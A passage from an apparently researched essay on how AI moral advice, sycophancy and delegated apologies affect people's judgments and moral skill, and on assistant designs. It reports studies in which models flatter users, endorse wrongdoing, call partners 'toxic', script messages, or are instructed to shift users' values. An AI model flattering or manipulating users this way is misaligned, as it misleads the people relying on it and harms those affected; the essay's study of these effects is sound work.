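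The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two kinds of advice was not statistically significant. Good reasons may still have helped a little, since the study could easily have missed a small effect. Advice with absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, towards the generous option.

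That backfire is the evidence for the "not blindly" in the paper's title. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each answer "seems good enough" before deferring to it. They hadn't predicted the backfire, however, and a problem with fortune-telling squirrels is easy to spot. The supposedly good advice also assured people that the uncle would "likely understand", which is convenient to believe when breaking a promise to him. The study didn't test whether participants would catch an argument that was fluent but wrong.

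The study doesn't quite prove deference either, because a recommendation to take the higher price, even without reasons, might lead someone to think of their own. Researchers could test for the moral understanding that Hills describes by giving participants a related case, such as a promise to a neighbour, a week later and without advice.

### When reasons seem to count

In other experiments, reasons mattered more. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. But many of the people interviewed after reading the reasoning praised the model itself, for its access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias. The reasoning may have persuaded them partly by making the model seem trustworthy, which would mean they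 were partly deferring to it.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after a model argued against it. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which people gave others' advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their own judgments. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of people who switched sides and the second is how far people typically move toward the advice.

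Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT influenced decisions much as an expert did, but some decisions were resistant to both, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence. Ruth may therefore be harder to influence if she is already furious with Paul, and easier if she is worried about making a mistake.

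Findings are more consistent when AI advice is compared with human advice. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human moral advice. Telling people that advice comes from a machine therefore does little to weaken or strengthen its influence. Most of these studies measured judgments minutes after the advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the shifts in participants' moral views had grown two weeks later, but the study had only 53 participants and used a chatbot instructed to change their views.

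### How good the advice is

Heavy deference to a model's moral advice would be easier to defend if the advice were nearly always right. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found some systematic faults. It compared four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to report unethical practices at work. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people.

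They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. GPT-4o was the exception to this second bias, according to an earlier abstract by Cheung and colleagues. If Ruth asks "Should I tell Anna?", both biases favour silence. If she asks "Should I keep this from Anna?", a "no" means telling her, so the two biases conflict. Ruth would probably not suspect that her wording mattered.

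Both biases likely come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases and the version without that training did not. Maier told Dolan that the researchers hadn't tested how far biased advice sways users. Given the trolley and laptop results, it probably sways them at least a little.

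A good adviser also has to notice which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare six models' analyses of moral problems with analyses by members of the public. On 12 published dilemmas, every model did at least as well as the public on each of five measures, such as weighing the relevant facts and seeing what further information would help. The researchers then wrote new stories in which irrelevant details surrounded the important facts. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at picking out what mattered, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well.

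These differences are moderate. Claude's score, the lowest, implies that a rater would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The human answers were also the best of several for each story, which made them harder to beat. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, though this could be because the raters weren't experts and may not have valued what philosophers add.

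The moral advice a person follows can also depend on how the question is formatted and which model they use. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer. MINT Lab's survey *Language Model Moral Competence* cites a comparison of models on stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 86.9%.

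Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may well do better on the same tests. But models that improve in other ways don't automatically give better moral advice. In the studies that MINT Lab reviews, some mid-size models beat larger ones at moral reasoning, and some updates moved a model further from human preferences. Krügel and colleagues report that later versions of ChatGPT stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. But that problem is easier to recognise than Ruth's question, which looks like thousands of other questions about friends.

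### Better than the newspaper's ethicist?

People often rate a model's moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times' "The Ethicist" column. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

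Appiah's letters have no agreed right answers, so the ratings show which advice people preferred, not which was right, as the word "perceived" in the paper's title suggests. Style may explain part of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about a similar experiment, which compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. The raters in the Appiah study were also reading about other people's problems. A reply that sounds balanced and kind to an onlooker might be useless to the person who has to act on it, or might just tell that person what they hoped to hear.

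### An adviser that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

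The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No" when asked whether the person was in the wrong, and called their intention to clean up "commendable". A general tendency to answer "no" would also favour the user in questions of this form, so it might account for some of the apparent flattery.

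Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and the rest talked to one that disapproved. On 7-point scales, the first group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the second did, and half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

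The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in someone else's conflict. Those who read agreeable replies felt 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. Making the tone warmer or more neutral, or telling people that the reply came from a human, made no significant difference to these judgments. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

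Because every participant received either approval or disapproval, the experiments can't show how much of the gap between the groups comes from flattery and how much from criticism. A disapproving model may have made some people more willing to apologise than they would have been alone. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their conflict and owed nobody an apology. The agreeable model would have backed them either way, so they couldn't tell from its approval whether they were right.

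People nevertheless trusted the agreeable model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". Deferring to a flattering model is especially unhelpful in a quarrel, because the user gets their own account back with what looks like independent support, while a friend would at least offer a separate view.

The woman with the birthday letter had decided she owed her friend an apology before she opened the chatbot. Suppose she had first typed that she was exhausted, couldn't face a big party, had said she was ill to avoid hurting anyone, and now had a friend making a fuss about a photograph. An agreeable model might reply that she was right to protect her energy and that her friend should respect her boundaries. She could then feel better and have no reason to ask for a draft apology.

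Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. An apology that is never sent can't incur a disclosure penalty. The friend would know only that the woman had lied to her and didn't seem sorry, with no label or odd phrasing to make her suspect a chatbot.

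## Whether habitual delegation erodes moral skill

Vallor fears moral deskilling wherever machines take over the decisions that people learn from. A woman who lets an agreeable chatbot talk her out of one apology misses a chance to repair a friendship. If she takes every quarrel to a chatbot for five years, she may also get worse at noticing when she owes an apology and at working out what it should say.

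### What direct proof would look like

Researchers would need to test the moral skill of several hundred people, then randomly assign half of them to use an assistant for their apologies, quarrels and moral questions for six months, and the other half to go without one. Everyone would then take a second test unaided. Without random assignment, heavy users might score badly only because people who find apologies hard use chatbots more. And if people could use the assistant in the final test, a good letter would not be evidence of the writer's own ability.

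Such a study would be hard to run. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting a fairly small effect of 0.3 would take about 180 people per group if everyone followed instructions. In early pilots of the programming experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. If 30% of the comparison group used a chatbot as much as the other group did, the measured effect would shrink from 0.3 to 0.21, and each group would need about 360 people. The pilots lasted about an hour, and abstaining for six months would be much harder.

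As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested whether habitual delegation erodes moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the literature on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual. It mentions one classroom study, which found a modest link between AI and the students' development but didn't assign students at random.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) has the design closest to a test of whether habitual delegation erodes moral skill. Its 124 participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that the researchers had given a moral outlook, and two weeks after that everyone judged the dilemmas alone again. But participants used the model in only one session, and the study measured whether they leaned towards keeping moral rules or producing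 the best outcome. Someone can move from one to the other without getting better or worse at moral thinking. The lasting shifts in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* were also changes in what people valued. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, but those trials measured well-being and found no lasting benefit to it.

The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from other skills.

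### Doctors who go back to working unaided

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

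The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They are very unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors' attention lapsed, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

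The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors using the software in those months found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Such software usually raises detection, so either the doctors had become so much worse that it couldn't make up the difference, or the new patients had fewer adenomas. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce.

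Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial designed to look for both learning and deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided after AI |
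|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count adenomas and the Norwegian ones count growths of at least 5 millimetres, so figures can only be compared within a row. Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but most of that disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial can't rule out some deskilling, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. An editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, is also titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal",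 a label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

The Polish study is weak evidence about moral skill. Colonoscopy and moral life both require people to notice things that are easy to miss, but the doctors in the study had software marking the screen throughout an examination, several times a week, and nobody has an assistant that flags every slight to a colleague. Since the Norwegian trial, the study isn't conclusive about colonoscopy either.

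### Learning a skill with help

Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI help stops people from acquiring a skill. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = 0.74) and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with the assistant and 67% for the group without it.

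The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Among those with the assistant, scores varied greatly with how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
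| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. The groups were also tiny.

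This experiment applies better than the colonoscopy studies to people who are still learning, because it assigned the assistant at random and tested everyone without it. But it covered only a single session with adults, and it tested a skill in which mistakes produce error messages. A person who apologises for the wrong thing may get only a polite reply that doesn't reveal the mistake.

Shen and Tamkin also cite work on tasks closer to personal messages. Wu and colleagues found that working with AI for a short time improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to the tasks they then did alone.

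### Essays and "cognitive debt"

The study that has drawn the most attention is the weakest of the three. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. According to The Decoder, most were college students, and they had 20 minutes for each essay, in three sessions over four months. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

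In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Those who switched to writing unaided didn't fully catch up. The researchers call the accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on that study, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people. They assume a medium effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the usual 80%, but 18 people in the crucial last session is very few by any standard. They also find that the study's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately after the switch. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain measurements and gave too little detail about how they corrected for chance findings.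 People who had used a search engine quoted their essays as accurately as those who had used nothing, which doesn't fit the idea that using any outside tool builds up a debt.

Writing an essay is similar to writing a letter, so someone who sends a chatbot's apology will plausibly remember less of it and feel that it is less their own. Neither would be a loss of moral skill. Stanković and colleagues think the differences reflect how much attention people paid during the task rather than how well they can learn.

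### What real conversations show

These experiments assigned people to use AI. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models grade conversations that show how much some people rely on AI by choice. On the scale for moral judgment, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild, and regularly using Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") counted as moderate. A typical severe remark was "I only trust your ethical guidance".

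Anthropic estimates that severe cases involving moral judgments occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and moderate ones in about 1 in 210. For actions, the rates are about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 113. Many of the severe judgment cases concerned romantic relationships, where Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave them, and users rarely pushed back. In one cluster of action cases, users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more in a conversation. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying, and users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes.

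This use seems the most likely to displace practice. Claude's summary of the cluster adds that users did it "without developing independent communication capacity", but a transcript can't establish that, because the same people may have written to their friends and relatives without help. Sharma and colleagues say that they measured outcomes, not capacities, and they looked at single conversations without following users over time. A user who says "I can't think for myself" may have felt that way long before trying a chatbot. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar problem among 299 students in technical subjects. The researchers who surveyed them proposed that delegation weakens ability and weaker ability leads to more delegation, but a survey at one point in time can't show which came first.

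The regrets are ambiguous evidence of eroded skill too. Someone who sends a scripted message and then writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" has been harmed, but has also noticed that the message was wrong for them, which is part of moral skill. A person who no longer notices might be more worrying. Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which someone adopted a moral judgment from Claude and later showed signs of regretting it. They warn against reading this as good news, since a person who has adopted the model's verdict may see nothing to regret.

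### What people might gain instead

Delegation could also leave moral skill unchanged or improve it. If a chatbot questions Ruth instead of giving her a verdict, she may ask herself similar questions next time, though no study seems to have tested this. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that an agreeable chatbot would make her less likely to question herself, since such chatbots left people surer that they were right.

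People may also swap one skill for another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) discusses Vallor's hope that people who hand technical skills to machines might concentrate on humanistic ones such as judgment. It also warns that a machine might always take over the same narrow task first. For apologies, that task would be the wording, and the sender would judge drafts instead of composing them. A sender who rejects three drafts because each one hides the lie they are apologizing for is exercising moral judgment.

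It is less clear that people can learn to judge drafts without ever writing any. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI help fell furthest behind those without it on finding errors, the skill they would need to check a machine's work. Someone who has never struggled to admit a lie may not notice that a fluent draft avoids admitting it. This matters much less for an adult who has been through decades of quarrels.

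Some people have little practice to lose, such as a man who has avoided every difficult conversation since his twenties. If a chatbot gets him to send an apology, he has to read it, decide whether it is true and face the reply. An average across all users could hide a gain for people like him and a loss for people who used to write their own letters.

The amount of practice people lose by delegating apologies also depends on how often they apologise. Suppose someone owes four serious apologies a year and makes twenty small moral decisions a day. Delegating all four apologies would remove a tiny share of their moral practice but all of their practice at serious apologies. With so few occasions, they may need every one to maintain the skill.

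### Measuring moral skill

The two easiest measures of moral skill are self-reports and dilemma scores, and both have serious faults. People often can't tell how much a machine has influenced them. Most participants in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, for example, thought the machine's advice had made no difference to them. Claude users rated conversations in which they seemed to be handing over judgments or actions more favorably than average, and ratings fell below average only where there were signs that they had acted on the result. Self-reports can still be useful, since Shen and Tamkin's participants without AI correctly said they had learned more. But those participants had just spent half an hour on a task that gave them feedback on their mistakes, which people seldom get in a quarrel.

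A dilemma score records what people choose after a researcher has selected the facts and listed the options, so it misses much of the work of moral deliberation, which is identifying those facts and options. It also doesn't measure how well people reasoned. Two people can both refuse to push a stranger off a bridge to save others, one after careful thought and the other without reading the whole question.

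Testing the parts of moral skill separately would be better. For perspective-taking, researchers could film two friends discussing a real disagreement, ask each what they felt at certain moments, and see how closely a participant who watches the film can guess their answers. To test whether people notice a wrong, researchers could bury one, such as a manager taking credit for a junior colleague's work, in a long exchange of office emails. They could then ask participants only what should happen next, since asking whether anyone behaved badly would suggest that someone had.

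Participants' reasons are harder to score. Raters who don't know which group a participant belongs to could judge how well an explanation deals with the facts, but they may reward fluent writing. A follow-up case would also help by showing whether participants can apply their reasons or only repeat them.

The most convincing measure of moral skill would be whether a person's apologies help repair real relationships. A month after a quarrel, researchers could ask the injured person whether the apology named the right wrong and whether the offender had kept any promises. The answers would also depend on how bad the wrong was and how forgiving the injured person is, so researchers would need to study a great many quarrels to detect a modest difference in skill.

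The colonoscopy results also suggest caution about relying on formal tests. If the Polish doctors' attention lapsed while their ability stayed intact, a test on which they were trying hard might have missed the problem. Likewise, people who rely on chatbots could do well on a moral test in a laboratory and still fail to notice that they had hurt someone at dinner.

### Adults and young people

The evidence is too limited to show whether delegation erodes moral skill in adults. Someone who has a chatbot write every difficult message for years will probably find it harder to write one alone, at least at first. A broader decline, in which they also stop noticing wrongs or seeing other people's points of view, is possible, but no direct evidence supports it. Most adults still often practice these skills in conversations where they can't stop to consult anything.

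There is more reason to worry about young people, because the evidence that AI hinders learning is more consistent than the evidence that it erodes established skills. Besides the programming experiment, *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained. If moral learning works the same way, a teenager who has a chatbot settle every falling-out may learn less from each one.

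That "if" is uncertain, because Shen and Tamkin's participants were adults, most of them with degrees, and the tutoring data concern schoolwork. A student can skip homework and face no one, but a teenager who sends a chatbot's apology still has to see the friend afterwards. Teenagers also learn by watching their parents and friends make up after a quarrel, which a chatbot doesn't prevent. In Norway, the less experienced doctors showed no measurable harm after a period of AI help. They were still learning, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and a fourteen-year-old may not yet have had that much practice at apologising.

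## How the design of an assistant could protect sincerity and moral skill

A fourteen-year-old who asks a chatbot for an apology will usually get a finished one. Developers could make the assistant respond differently, for instance by asking what happened before it writes anything. Such choices might protect the friend who receives the apology as well as the teenager's moral skill, but they require more time and effort from users, who can switch to another chatbot if they dislike them.

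### One missed wedding, three assistants

Suppose a man called Tom types "write an apology to my sister for missing her wedding". The request leaves out almost everything that matters. Tom missed the wedding for a trade fair he could have skipped. His sister Claire had asked him to give a reading. He cancelled two days before the wedding, and a cousin read in his place.

A ghostwriting assistant writes the letter at once. It has none of this information, so it writes that Tom is heartbroken that he couldn't be there and would love to see the photographs. "Couldn't" is false, and the letter doesn't mention the reading. Tom may notice both problems and fix them, but the letter reads well and nothing prompts him to check it.

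An interviewing assistant first asks what happened, when Claire found out, what Tom regrets most and what he is willing to do about it. To answer, Tom has to type that he could have skipped the fair. When asked what he regrets most, he realises that the reading bothers him more than the absence. The assistant then writes four paragraphs from his answers. This is assisted drafting because Tom supplied the admission, the regret and the offer, although he wrote none of the final sentences.

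A coaching assistant asks Tom to write the first draft himself. He types, "Sorry I couldn't make it, work was mad." The assistant asks whether "couldn't" is accurate, and how Claire might have felt when the cousin stood up to read. It doesn't suggest any wording. After half an hour Tom has six plain sentences, one of them awkward.

| Assistant | What Tom contributes | Tom's time | Likeliest failure |
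|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter | A one-line request | A minute | Tom leaves in an invented excuse |
| Interviewer | The facts, the admission and the offer | Five minutes | Tom gives one-word answers and the assistant fills in the rest |
| Coach | All of that and the wording | Half an hour | Tom gives up and sends nothing |

### Help with the writing

One experiment has compared guided and unguided help, though not for apologies. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people wrote replies to social media posts sceptical of vaccines. Some wrote alone and others with AI, in three different ways. They then rated their own messages.

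| How people wrote | Effectiveness | Reflects their genuine thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.35 |
| With unguided AI | 5.98 | 5.91 |
| With guided AI | 6.07 | 6.24 |

Both groups thought AI had made their messages more effective, but only the unguided group felt that their messages reflected their own thoughts significantly less than unaided writing did. The reported spreads imply that this drop was fairly small (*d* of about 0.35). Guidance may therefore keep the benefit and avoid much of the drop. The evidence for this is limited, because the guided group's score didn't differ significantly from the unguided group's either, and both groups fell by about half a point on another measure of authenticity. These were also the writers' opinions of their own messages, and Claire might not share Tom's opinion of his letter.

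*PeerPen* (2026) tested a writing assistant with 15 people who answer posts in online mental health communities. The assistant eased some of the mental and emotional burden of composing a reply and showed them other ways to express support, but they preferred help that let them control both what they said and how they said it. An interviewing assistant would let them control only what they said, since it writes the sentences itself.

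*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) suggests that a coach that offers no wording may be too strict. The study's software suggested rewrites of replies that users of TalkLife, a peer support platform, had drafted. About 70% of those who received the suggestions said they felt more confident about supporting others afterwards. The researchers also tested software that only classified the replies, and other TalkLife users preferred the resulting messages just 38% of the time. That version scored higher on an automatic measure of empathy, so a developer who relied on such scores could pick the less helpful design. The reported confidence also doesn't show that users could write a kind reply without the software, which is what matters for moral skill.

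Developers could also build an assistant that only edits, correcting Tom's grammar and untangling his sentences without adding content. Glikson and Asscher's finding that limited use did no harm gives this design some support among colleagues, and someone writing in a second language would lose little by it. But if Tom writes an excuse, the assistant would only improve its wording. Editing can also subtly change an admission, for example by turning "I chose to go to the fair" into "I ended up at the fair". An assistant that only edits also can't help someone who is unable to start writing.

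One weakness of interviewing is that typing answers is tedious. A developer who wants to keep impatient users will be tempted to offer ready-made answers to tap, such as "I feel terrible about it". Tom would then be selecting an expression of remorse instead of finding his own words, and the interview would lose most of its value.

With any of these designs, Claire may still think less of Tom than if he had written alone. In the studies by Claessens and colleagues, people thought less of someone who had openly used AI for an apology, even if only for ideas and feedback. The interviewer and the coach are better at making Tom think than at protecting his reputation. But they make the letter more likely to mention the reading, and Claire would probably notice if it didn't.

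### Advice about whether to apologise

Tom might first ask the assistant whether he owes Claire an apology, given that she knows how his job works. The main danger is a sycophantic answer. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy made people less willing to apologise.

In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Willison (2026) quotes the results, which show sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the roughly 38,000 guidance conversations analysed, so they would account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

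Reducing sycophancy has the best experimental support of the possible changes to moral advice, but it could be overdone. If Claire had refused to invite Tom's husband, Tom might owe her nothing, and an assistant that had learned to push back could talk him into a humiliating apology. The classifier's criteria also mostly concern how an assistant speaks, so an assistant could be frank and firm and still accept Tom's claim that Claire "was fine with it", because it has heard only his side.

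As one remedy, the assistant could bring in the absent person's point of view, which the agreeable replies in Cheng's experiments tended to leave out. It could tell Tom how Claire probably feels or ask him how she would describe the day. Asking seems safer. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, and found that the most common subject was what a third person thought or felt. Claude sometimes offered a diagnosis, such as calling a man "clearly a narcissist". A moving paragraph about Claire's disappointment could be just as unfounded, even if it pushed Tom towards kindness.

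The assistant's questions could also harm Claire, since Tom may answer by typing in things she told him in confidence. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (2026), a design study with 24 participants, found subtle privacy harms to people drawn in by someone else's use of social AI, and found that such AI often worsened the problems between people that it was meant to ease. A study this small can show how this happens but not how often. An assistant could limit the privacy harm by asking Tom to think about a question without typing the answer, but then it couldn't tell whether he had thought about it.

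An assistant could add reasons on several sides to its verdict, but in the trolley and laptop experiments people followed a recommendation about as readily with reasons as without them. If Tom is given three arguments and then "you should apologise", he may well skip to the verdict. Leaving out the verdict would be a bigger change than adding arguments to it. But presenting several sides can mislead when the case is clear. Tom broke a promise for a trade fair he could have skipped, so a paragraph on the demands of modern careers would mostly give him an excuse.

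The case for an assistant asking questions before it gives any view rests largely on Lara's argument that moral assistants should strengthen people's capacity to decide, and on evidence from other skills. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the AI about concepts learned more than those who had it write all the code. But those programmers chose to ask, whereas a person who wants an answer and gets a question might think harder or might just get annoyed and demand the answer.

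Developers building an assistant that asks good questions also have few ways to test it. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 66 used fixed test cases and only two let the model act in a changing situation. Only 13 tested whether users could steer a model towards a different moral outlook, which an assistant would need in order to help Tom reason from his values instead of its own. *ClarifyDelphi*, from 2023, is the clearest test of whether a model can detect when it needs more information, and a model could do well on nearly all the other evaluations without asking any questions.

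### When the assistant acts for the user

If Tom tells an assistant with access to his email to "make things right with Claire", it might write the letter, send it, order flowers and answer her reply. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who had to write explicit rules for a machine were honest far more often than those who only set it a goal. That suggests an assistant should turn a vague goal into explicit choices before acting, so that Tom can still lie but has to choose the lie himself. It could ask, "Shall I give the trade fair as the reason, and admit that you could have skipped it?"

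The usual safeguard is cruder, a button for approving the message. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that interfaces keep telling people to check what AI does while giving them almost no means of doing so, and that long use of automation weakens the abilities that checking requires. Their position paper is about AI agents in general, but the same problem could arise with personal messages. Suppose an assistant sends 30 messages a day for Tom, and one in 300 contains something false that he didn't ask for. If he has to approve every message, he will be right to approve 299 for each one he ought to stop. That one turns up about once in ten days, and by then he has probably stopped reading the messages before approving them.

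It would be better for the assistant to ask Tom to confirm the claims he didn't supply. A question like "The letter says your flight was cancelled. Is that true?" takes a few seconds to answer, is hard to approve out of habit, and comes up only when the assistant has added something. This approach depends on the assistant noticing its own additions, and it wouldn't catch a letter in which every sentence is true but the reading is missing.

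The strongest measure is for an assistant to refuse to invent an excuse, even when Tom asks for one. He might then type the false excuse himself, but the die-roll results give some reason to think he wouldn't, since nearly everyone who reported the rolls themselves was honest. Refusals could also block ordinary tact and privacy. Perhaps Tom missed the wedding because he was in a clinic and doesn't want Claire to know. An assistant can refuse to make up a cancelled flight without insisting that he reveal the real reason.

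### Labels that tell the recipient

A messaging app could add a label to any message its assistant helped write. The label would correct the undue credit that recipients give senders when nobody mentions AI. In the experiments by Khadpe and colleagues, a label reading "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" made John's apology weaker evidence of his warmth.

That wording doesn't show how much the sender did, so it would be the same whichever of the three assistants Tom used. If the interview and the coaching earn him no more credit than ghostwriting, he has less reason to put up with them. A more informative label might read "Tom answered questions about what happened, and software wrote the letter from his answers". Claire could then judge what he had done, much as she can with a greeting card. Readers may not respond more kindly to such a label, given how Claessens's participants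 judged someone who had used AI only for ideas.

Labels are also easy to remove. Suppose chatbots write 40 of every 100 apologies and an app labels all 40, but 30 of those senders paste the text into another app to remove the label. Readers now see 10 labelled apologies and 90 unlabelled ones, including the 30 that chatbots wrote. Readers who take a missing label as proof that a person wrote the apology are more firmly mistaken about those 30 than they were before the app added labels. The 10 senders who keep the label may include many who needed the help most, such as people writing in a second language.

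Even if a label stays on, it may not make a message less persuasive. Khadpe and colleagues cite experiments in which arguments labelled as AI-written persuaded people as well as those labelled as human-written, even though people trusted the AI less. Claire could think less of Tom for using a chatbot and still believe that the flight was cancelled.

A private prompt to the sender avoids some of these problems. Before Tom copies the letter, the assistant could ask him whether Claire would mind if she knew how he wrote it. This doesn't reveal the help to Claire, and Tom can add his own sentence about it or rewrite the letter. But the question doesn't reduce the incentive to conceal the help, and a sender who has already decided to hide it will ignore the question.

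### What developers say and what their models do

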